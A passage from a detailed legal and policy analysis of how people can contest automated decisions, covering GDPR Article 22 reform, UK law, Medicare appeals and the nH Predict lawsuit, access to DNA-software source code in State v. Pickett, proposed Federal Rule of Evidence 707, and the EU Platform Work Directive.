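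Freiesleben and colleagues, whose paper on contesting decisions came up in the tenant's case, make a more general argument. An explanation may clash with common sense, but the clash shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar. Let d̂(x) be the model's decision for a person with data x, and d(x) the decision that such a person's real chance of repaying would justify. The paper calls the nurse's refusal *somewhere contestable* if

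d̂(x) ≠ d(x) for at least one x within a distance ε of his recorded data

Suppose a rejected applicant learns that an extra €50 of monthly income would have got him the loan, and he objects that €50 can't matter. If he is right, either his rejection or the approval of a slightly richer applicant must be wrong, and it could be the approval. He may also be mistaken, since any cut-off puts some nearly identical people on opposite sides.

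Other explanations prove even less. LIME, a method that estimates how each feature affects the model's result for people similar to a given applicant, might show that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised his chances. That would be a good reason to distrust the model's estimates for people like him, but it wouldn't show that correcting them would change any decision, let alone his.

The paper's strongest ground for contesting a decision is what it calls neglected overruling evidence, meaning facts that the software did not take into account and that would reverse the result. For the nurse, this could be savings large enough to repay the whole loan. He can send a bank statement before the decision without needing an explanation of the model. The same is true of the receipt for his phone bill. Explanations matter more to someone who suspects that the model itself is faulty, and both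 papers find them weak for that purpose.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, similar to the what-if access suggested for the tenant. The nurse could then learn whether the phone bill was decisive, although he would still need the receipt to prove the entry was wrong. They propose this for challenges to past decisions, but a lender could offer the same test on a provisional result.

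### Whether people find a contestable decision fairer

In an early online experiment, published in 2020, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several appeal designs with no appeal at all for unfavourable content-moderation decisions on social media. None of the designs made people rate the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people disputed the decision, but many also criticised the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal against one decision gave them no way to pursue those complaints.

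Later studies are more favourable. In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022), people chose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also considered human review with participation the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning.

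*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) tested a loan scenario on 267 people, varying whether there was an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether the applicant could contest the result. The ability to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This last finding raises a problem for Article 22, under which people lose the right to contest a decision if a human was meaningfully involved in it.

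The setting may explain the difference from the 2020 result. People know what a loan officer could reconsider, whereas many social media users doubt that a platform will consider their objections. The participants also judged scenarios rather than decisions about their own loans. None of the three studies tested a right to pause the process, and a procedure can seem fair without correcting any mistakes. The results support offering people a way to contest decisions, but they provide little evidence about whether it should come before or after the decision.

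### The plan to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal. The new wording would drop the right not to be subject to an automated decision and instead allow such decisions "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies. It would still ban all other such decisions, so the rewording alone may not change much.

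The addition to the contract exception is more important. It would let a lender rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The nurse's lender would no longer have to explain why it doesn't employ people to read applications. If it had several equally effective automated methods, it would have to choose a less intrusive one. The third paragraph, which contains the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, would not change.

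Businesses have a reasonable case for this. A human *could* make almost any decision about a contract, so if "necessary" is read strictly, the exception covers almost nothing. Lenders would then have to rely on explicit consent, which means little if the alternative is no loan. Customers want quick answers, and those unhappy with the answer would keep their right to contest it. Swedish employers have complained that governments are weakening the wider package, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* says the omnibus has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

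Civil-society groups see the proposal as a real loss. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making". Loans, insurance, phone plans and platform work all involve contracts, so a looser contract exception would cover many of the decisions that people most want to challenge. It would also shift protection from before the decision to after it. The nurse can currently argue that the software shouldn't be deciding his application at all, but under the proposal he would usually have to wait for a refusal and contest that.

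The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed at first to agree with the critics. Its draft of February 2026 appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. But part of the proposal returned in the second draft, in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, says the new text preserves the prohibition, the limited exceptions and the "rights-based nature" of the article. However, the recital still says that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law, so lenders would still get most of what the Commission offered them.

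Governments then took another six months to agree. In June, Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry group that welcomed the delay. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that ambassadors failed to adopt a text on 7 October. They agreed on a negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

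White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but not automated decisions. The Council revised its text several times after April, so the April note may not match the mandate's final wording on Article 22.

The mandate could also strengthen early challenges by extending the right to object under Article 21 to all processing of personal data by AI, whatever its legal basis, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). If the lender's scoring software counts as AI, the nurse could object to the lender as well as to the agency. In April, the Council's presidency had wanted to drop the Commission's separate article on AI, partly because an unconditional right to object might be hard to put into practice. Even with the broader right, the lender could answer that it can't lend to someone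 whose data it isn't allowed to assess. The final wording would also determine whether such an objection freezes the data in the meantime.

Critics think the mandate gives AI companies too much in exchange. It would state expressly that they can develop and run AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, without people's consent. *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, says the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

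None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt a position before negotiations can start, and Rudl expects that in February 2027. A draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so much of it could still change.

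### The United Kingdom's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful there, unless they use sensitive data such as health records, for which stricter conditions remain. A British lender doesn't have to obtain explicit consent or show that automation is necessary for a contract.

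In return, the safeguards cover more decisions, including those authorised by law, to which the EU's minimum list doesn't apply. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, much as the Amsterdam court did, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

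The British version is weaker for early challenges. A borrower can no longer argue in advance that the lender lacks an exception, and the new safeguards concern decisions already taken. The borrower may still gain something, because if the lender relies on its legitimate interests instead of a contract, he can object under Article 21, which the UK has kept.

The Act also removed one of the few timetables for contesting automated decisions. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation that made a solely automated decision under a legal authorisation had to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to request a reconsideration or a new decision that wasn't solely automated. Even that procedure began only after the decision and didn't suspend it while the organisation reconsidered.

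## Medicare appeals decided before care is cut off

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. If a Medicare patient learns on Monday that her nursing-home care will end on Wednesday, she can usually get an outside reviewer to rule on the decision by Friday. She doesn't need to know whether software played any part in it. Under the GDPR, by comparison, a lender can take a month just to answer a complaint.

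In original Medicare, the government pays hospitals and other providers directly. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the plans. Each insurer bids a projected monthly cost per member, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, approves the rates. The insurer isn't paid more when a member stays longer in a nursing home, so it gains from shorter stays. This discourages waste, but it also gives the insurer a reason to stop paying too soon.

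### Software that predicts the length of a stay

Many older patients still need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy when they leave hospital. They receive this *post-acute care* at home or in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home with medical staff). naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need this care. UnitedHealth renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

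The software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and projects the length of the stay in days (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The estimate can help a family arrange help at home in advance, but it becomes dangerous if staff treat it as a limit, since some patients recover more slowly than others with similar records. Potter, a former insurance executive, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages.

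In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. They have to consider the patient's own condition. A patient can't easily tell whether her insurer did so, because the standard notice doesn't have to mention software.

### A fast appeal from Monday to Friday

Suppose a woman with original Medicare is in a nursing home after breaking her hip. The federal rules in eCFR's *Procedures and Beneficiary Rights for Expedited Determinations and Reconsiderations*, as they stood in August 2026, require the home to give her written notice at least two days before her covered care ends. She gets the notice on Monday for care ending on Wednesday.

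She then has until noon on Tuesday to appeal, by phone or in writing. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. The QIO tells the nursing home the same day, and by close of business the home must send her records to the QIO and a detailed explanation to her. She therefore has to appeal before she sees the full reasons.

The QIO reads the records, asks for her view and lets the home explain its decision. She doesn't have to submit evidence, because the home has to prove that ending her care is correct. By contrast, a party challenging an arbitrator under the Model Law has to show circumstances that justify its doubts. The QIO must rule within 72 hours of her request, by noon on Friday. If she loses, she has until noon the next day to ask a second contractor to reconsider, which normally has another 72 hours to decide.

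In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides whether to stop paying. A patient who appeals on time goes directly to the QIO instead of the insurer, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. The deadline is again noon on the day after the notice arrives, according to the rule's text on FindLaw, but a second review can take up to 14 days. Insurers had also found ways to keep some decisions out of the appeals system. In 2025, CMS clarified that a decision an insurer makes while a patient is receiving care counts as a formal determination, which the patient can appeal, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS issues CY 2026 MA and Part D final rule* (2025).

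Medicare's public guide, *Fast appeals*, instead gives the deadline as noon on the day before coverage ends. The two deadlines are the same if the notice comes exactly two days before coverage ends. If it comes five days before, a patient who follows the guide could miss the deadline in the regulation, so the earlier deadline is safer to follow.

Medicare Advantage patients used to have to take late appeals to the insurer that had just decided against them, and they lost the right to appeal if they left the facility. CMS (2024) changed both rules, so the QIO now reviews late appeals too, and patients can still appeal after leaving. But the public guide still directs patients who appeal late to their insurer. In original Medicare, late appeals also go to the QIO, but without the 72-hour limit or the protection against bills.

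### Who pays during the review

A hospital patient has stronger protection. She can appeal as late as the day of her discharge, and the QIO has one day to decide once it has the information it needs. She can stay in the hospital while she waits. Even if she loses, she pays only the usual deductible and her ordinary share of the costs for care up to noon on the day after the decision.

A nursing home cannot bill its patient for the disputed days during the review, but coverage still ends on the date in the notice unless the QIO reverses the decision. If the woman with the broken hip loses on Friday, she may have to pay for the days since Wednesday.

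| | Hospital discharge | Nursing-home or home care |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | The patient | The patient; for home care under original Medicare, a doctor must also certify a significant health risk |
| On what ground? | She still needs hospital care | She still needs the care |
| By when? | The day of discharge | Noon on the day after the notice |
| Who rules? | The QIO, within a day of getting the information | The QIO, within 72 hours of the request in original Medicare |
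| Does the process stop? | Yes, and she keeps her coverage during the review | The provider can't bill her yet, but she may owe the money if she loses |
| What follows? | Coverage continues while she needs the care | Coverage continues until a new notice |

These rules cover patients who appeal on time. In Medicare Advantage, hospital coverage can also depend on whether the admission was urgent or authorised by the insurer.

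The QIO's reviewer starts from the medical records, so the patient gets much of what a replacement decision-maker would give her without having to prove that the software is biased. But the QIO doesn't rule on whether the insurer should use nH Predict at all, and the protection lasts only until the next notice. The insurer can run the software on her again the following week, and she would then have to appeal again.

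### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that somebody appealed on his behalf and that the company didn't cover the later care.

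His estate and other patients' families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth Group says this is false. In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed because the insurer had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families can therefore still argue that the wrong decision-maker handled the cases, but years too late to challenge the decisions while they were being made.

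In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026), the judge handling the exchange of evidence ruled mostly for the families. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, along with its internal AI Review Board's records on the software. The company does not have to hand over the software's source code, rules or underlying data.

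The case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group said that the lawyers had not yet questioned any fact witnesses under oath. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the company add a defence based on CMS's approval of its rates and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case is due to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because in September the court also told both sides to propose new deadlines.

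The March order also cites an October 2024 investigation by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The Senate report puts the rate at 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures cover requests to approve care before it starts, so they don't measure how often the insurer cut a stay short. They also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in how the insurer handled requests.

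### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The families allege that patients who appeal these denials win about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Potter points out that the 90% figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed, though many people have since repeated it as a "90% error rate".

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume that the reviewers are always right. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong, so the error rate for all denials could be anywhere between

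a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

With the families' figures, the range runs from 0.18% to 99.98%, so the reversal rate alone reveals almost nothing about the overall error rate.

The 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers, taken from data they report to CMS, narrow the range only a little. According to Potter, the insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If the figures were exactly 12% and 80%, the error rate would be between 9.6% and 97.6%.

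People with a strong case and a doctor willing to write a letter are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. Some denials are also reversed because the doctor sends records the insurer hadn't seen. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal, so we can't assume that the denials nobody appealed were correct.

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general published a review of 250 refusals of prior approval that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate is bad, but it is far below 80 or 90%. If it held for the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, about 416,000 of them would have been wrong. No comparable sample exists for decisions to end post-acute care early, so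 the error rate there could be higher or lower.

The low number of appeals may be the more serious problem. Suppose an insurer wrongly cuts off care for 13,000 of 100,000 patients whose care it ends. If 0.2% of the 100,000 appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, 180 patients win. Even if every win corrects a real mistake, appeals fix only 1.4% of the mistakes. The fast appeal works well for the people who use it, but it can't do much about an insurer's overall practice if hardly anyone appeals.

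One likely reason is money. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says patients often don't appeal because they couldn't afford to pay for the care if they lost, so they may leave the nursing home instead. Its members earn more when patients stay longer, but its explanation is consistent with the billing rule. The short deadline probably discourages appeals too, since a sick person or a relative has less than a day and a half to read the notice and call.

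### When the Constitution requires a hearing first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York had stopped some families' welfare payments and offered them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because stopping aid could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Recipients must get notice that explains the reasons, and be able to speak and to question witnesses against them. The person who rules must be impartial and not have helped make the decision under review.

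Six years later, the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's payments after considering a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctors. He wanted a hearing before the payments ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it.
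3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on poverty, and that written medical reports are a better basis than testimony for deciding most of these cases. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that losing the benefits had led to foreclosure on the Eldridges' home and repossession of their furniture, so the family had to sleep in one bed.

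Both sides in *Mathews* also used reversal rates, which were 58.6% or 3.3% depending on which cases they counted. The Court thought such numbers seldom settle whether a procedure is fair.

Congress later let people who appeal the loss of disability benefits keep their payments in the meantime, though they may have to repay the money if they lose. Similarly, people on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, normally keep a benefit until the ruling if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect. Both rules give an appeal full suspensive effect, like the automatic suspension at ICSID and unlike the GDPR's restriction, which freezes only the data.

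It is less clear whether the Constitution binds a private insurer that administers a public benefit. In the class action *Grijalva v. Shalala*, Medicare patients in private plans argued that it does, and the case settled. A key part of the settlement was that CMS would propose fast outside reviews of decisions to end care (Federal Register, 2003). Regulations now give patients in these plans that fast appeal, so they can use it without winning the constitutional argument.

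### What it costs to keep paying

The *Mathews* factors suggest a simple comparison, although the Court didn't express them as a formula. Let p be the chance that a cut-off is wrong, H the harm to the patient if it is, c the daily cost of care, and d the number of extra days that the review takes. If the cut-off was wrong, Medicare owed the money anyway, so continued payment is wasteful only when the cut-off was right. Paying during the review is worth it if

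p × H > (1 − p) × c × d

Take a nursing home that costs $400 a day (an invented but plausible figure). The table gives the harm above which payment should continue.

| Chance that the cut-off is wrong | Two-day review | Sixty-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | $5,350 | $160,600 |
| 50% | $800 | $24,000 |
| 80% | $200 | $6,000 |

Continued payment is easy to justify during a two-day review. Even at 13%, it would be justified if one in three wrongful cut-offs led to a $17,000 hospital stay. Continuing payment through a 60-day review costs 30 times as much. The harm of going without care also grows with time, but probably less than thirtyfold, because some of it comes from the departure itself. A patient who goes home too early can fall on the first night, and someone else may take her bed.

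The reversal rate is the right figure for p here because only patients who appeal get the extra days. If appealing cost nothing, more people with weak cases would probably appeal, and p would fall. That possible drop is a good objection to paying for two months of review, but it matters much less when each losing appeal costs $800.

Under the current rule, a nursing-home patient who loses an appeal pays that $800. Extending the hospital rule to nursing homes would shift the cost to Medicare or the insurer, which can afford it much more easily. It would also remove the deterrent to appealing that LeadingAge describes. The comparison leaves out pain and fear, which are hard to price, but counting them would strengthen the case for paying.

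### Idaho's formula for disability budgets

A fast appeal can correct one patient's cut-off, but it can't be used to examine a formula that makes the same mistake for thousands of people. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the 2012 lawsuit over Idaho's Medicaid care budgets, a court both corrected individual cuts and examined the formula behind them. The yearly budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities had fallen sharply, and the notices didn't properly explain why.

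The judge barred the state from reducing budgets without adequate notice while the lawsuit continued, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In 2016, the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer at the ACLU of Idaho, the state had discarded about two thirds of its records before building the formula, largely because of errors in the data.

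The order mattered because the participants waited four years for a ruling on the formula and could otherwise have spent those years on budgets that didn't cover their care. Lokken's family had to pay for his care, and no court has stopped UnitedHealth from using nH Predict while their case continues. The Idaho plaintiffs had the advantage of suing a state, which the Constitution clearly binds.

### Approval before treatment starts

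Doctors treating patients with original Medicare have seldom needed permission in advance. Original Medicare carried out fewer than 400,000 advance reviews in 2023, against nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage, according to Potter. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, some nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. Any decision to refuse a request must be made by a human clinician.

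The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. CMS adjusts their pay for the quality of their work, which should discourage careless refusals. But they still have a financial interest in the outcome, which would disqualify a US federal judge, and patients cannot request a different company.

They can't appeal a refusal at this stage either, because it doesn't count as a formal decision on a claim. The doctor can resubmit the request with better evidence as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. She can also treat the patient anyway, wait for Medicare to reject the claim and then appeal through the ordinary system, where the first level alone can take 60 days. A doctor can skip the request altogether, but then the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. Few doctors will want to implant an expensive device without knowing whether anyone will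 pay for it.

Suspensive effect wouldn't help these patients, because they aren't yet receiving the treatment. *Goldberg* and the fast appeal both protect people who are already receiving benefits or care. A patient waiting for a nerve stimulator would gain more from the fast appeal's other feature, a ruling within 72 hours from a reviewer who doesn't profit from a denial.

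## Defendants and workers who can have software examined

The families suing UnitedHealth won access to internal records on nH Predict but not to its source code. Some criminal defendants have won access to source code. In Europe, workers' representatives can bring in an expert while an employer is still planning to introduce a system. Both are forms of party-triggered audit, in which the affected party starts the inspection.

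### Software that interprets mixed DNA

Forensic laboratories measure DNA fragments at a fixed set of locations, called *loci*, rather than reading a person's whole genome. At each locus, a person inherits one variant, or *allele*, from each parent, and alleles differ in length. If a swab contains only one person's DNA, an analyst can compare the list of alleles directly with a suspect's.

DNA from a gun that several people have handled is much harder to interpret. Their alleles overlap, and some may not show up because there is too little DNA. Contamination can add a stray allele, and the copying process creates false peaks that can look like real alleles or hide them. Analysts often can't tell how many people contributed.

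*Probabilistic genotyping* software uses a statistical model to interpret these mixtures. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 10,000 means the laboratory's data would be 10,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed as if he had not. The odds of his guilt also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 10,000 to one.

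The overall ratio is roughly the product of the ratios at each locus, so a small programming choice can have a large effect. Suppose all the loci but one give a combined ratio of 10,000, and the last gives 0.05 because the suspect's alleles seem to be missing there. The overall ratio is 500, but if the program leaves out the last locus without any notice, it reports 10,000.

### What the defence wanted to see in State v. Pickett

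New Jersey appeal judges first considered a program of this kind in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court. In April 2017, two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Traditional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the swabs from the guns were too poor to analyze that way. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele also linked Pickett to the revolver. It did not link the other man to any of the samples.

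No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally considered it reliable. (New Jersey has since changed this test for criminal cases.) Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics who wrote the program's code, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, design and testing documents, and records of bugs and changes.

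Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret in a market where at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He also considered it irrelevant, because the defence already had more than thirty validation studies, in which researchers had run the program on DNA samples and assessed the results. Reading all 170,000 lines, he added, would take one person about eight and a half years. (This assumes ten lines an hour and a 2,000-hour working year.)

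Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but on strict terms. A defence expert could look at the code on a computer the company provided, under supervision and on video. He could take notes only by hand and had to surrender them afterwards. Any breach would automatically cost him $1 million. Nathaniel Adams, the engineer the defence had hired, objected that he couldn't run the code or email colleagues in biology and statistics. The company later let experts keep their notes, but still insisted on handwriting and the automatic penalty. The judge postponed the argument at least seven times while the two sides negotiated, and in June 2020 he refused the defence's request.

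### Why the appeal judges ordered access

The appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021, 22 months after Perlin's testimony and before anyone had cross-examined him. They held that a defendant can have the source code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The defendant first has to show a particular need, and a trial judge should consider four factors:

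1. Whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert.
2. How specific the request is.
3. How the court can protect the company's intellectual property.
4. Anything else that is unusual about the case.

On the first factor, the judges relied on a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, who recommended that independent evaluators check both the statistical method and whether the software carries it out correctly. Nobody had done the second check for TrueAllele. Seven of its 36 validation studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. According to Upturn, a group that campaigns for fairer technology, the version Cybergenetics used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

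Eighteen other courts had refused to allow independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges found that these courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and each other, and called the result a "house of cards". The criticism is fair, but most defendants who have asked for this code have not received it.

Under the fourth factor, the judges noted that there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with. A laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, but no measurement can show that the right ratio for a given swab is 500.

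They left the details of the protective order to the trial judge but clearly disapproved of the automatic penalty. The model order of a federal court in northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases, has no such penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. The defence had proposed an order that barred anyone with an interest in competing software and threatened civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations.

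The ruling is of limited help because a defendant needs an expert before they can get the material for that expert to examine. In 2020, the same court had overturned an order to disclose the algorithms in a ballistics program because nothing concrete in the record supported it. Pickett's expert, Adams, had already reviewed two other DNA programs and wrote a 24-page declaration. A defendant whose lawyer can't find or pay for a similar expert may not get past the first factor.

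### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

One of those two programs was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge enforced a subpoena for it.

The review found that FST removed some loci from the calculation without alerting the user. Neither the published papers nor the validation documents mentioned this. A published code fragment shows that the program drops data when a sum of frequencies exceeds 0.97. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt, and that these discoveries led a court to overturn a high-profile conviction. The function may have been added after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different program from the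 one analysts used.

The medical examiner's office announced after the disclosure that it would phase out FST, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the errors were the reason. Much of this account comes from briefs supporting Pickett, and the court gave no figure for how many of the thousands of FST results were wrong. Still, the hidden function is strong evidence that reading code is useful, because people outside the laboratory could not have learned about it from the papers.

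The other program, STRmix, is a weaker example. The judges wrote that independent reviewers of its code had found false results in 60 cases, but later in the opinion they accepted that testing, rather than reading the code, had first revealed the errors. Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) said in a correction that some of what the briefs reported about its software was wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

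The *Pickett* ruling doesn't bind federal courts, where Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on reliable methods, including any software the expert used. But a party might offer a program's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might present a facial recognition match from a system he can't explain. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to that output.

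A judicial advisory committee published the proposal in August 2025 and revised it after public comment. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which would require the party offering the evidence to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive fair notice.

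The rule would not have affected Pickett, because Perlin testified as an expert. It also would not give anyone a right to inspect software. But under the draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If a company refused access, its system's output would be harder to use in court. This might work better than litigating each defendant's request separately, because the prosecution would have its own reason to demand openness from its supplier.

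Supporters say the gap already matters. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about patterns and relationships in those contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

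The Justice Department replied that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert. It also worried that the rule would cover many common technologies that combine AI with other software. Others objected to the original wording, which referred to "machine-generated" evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that this, taken literally, would include a computer printout. The group also warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

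The revised draft addresses much of this criticism by referring to "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requiring an expert. It does less to address the Justice Department's concern, because its definition of AI still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The claim that there is no problem yet is harder to assess, since a defendant can object to an AI conclusion only if he knows software produced it.

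Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the original rule, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to Furman. In May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to advance the revised draft. The committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether federal courts need the rule, as Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains.

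The rule's prospects now look poor. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a federal defendant has to rely on the existing rules and a judge willing to order disclosure.

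### Couriers and drivers under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. If a platform's software flags a courier for fraud, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close her account. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

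These rights are stronger than those in Article 22 of the GDPR, because they also apply when software only supported a human's decision. The drivers who sued Uber and Ola had to argue in court for years about how much a human had been involved. But the directive doesn't require the platform to keep the courier's account open during the review, so she may lose two weeks' income even if she wins.

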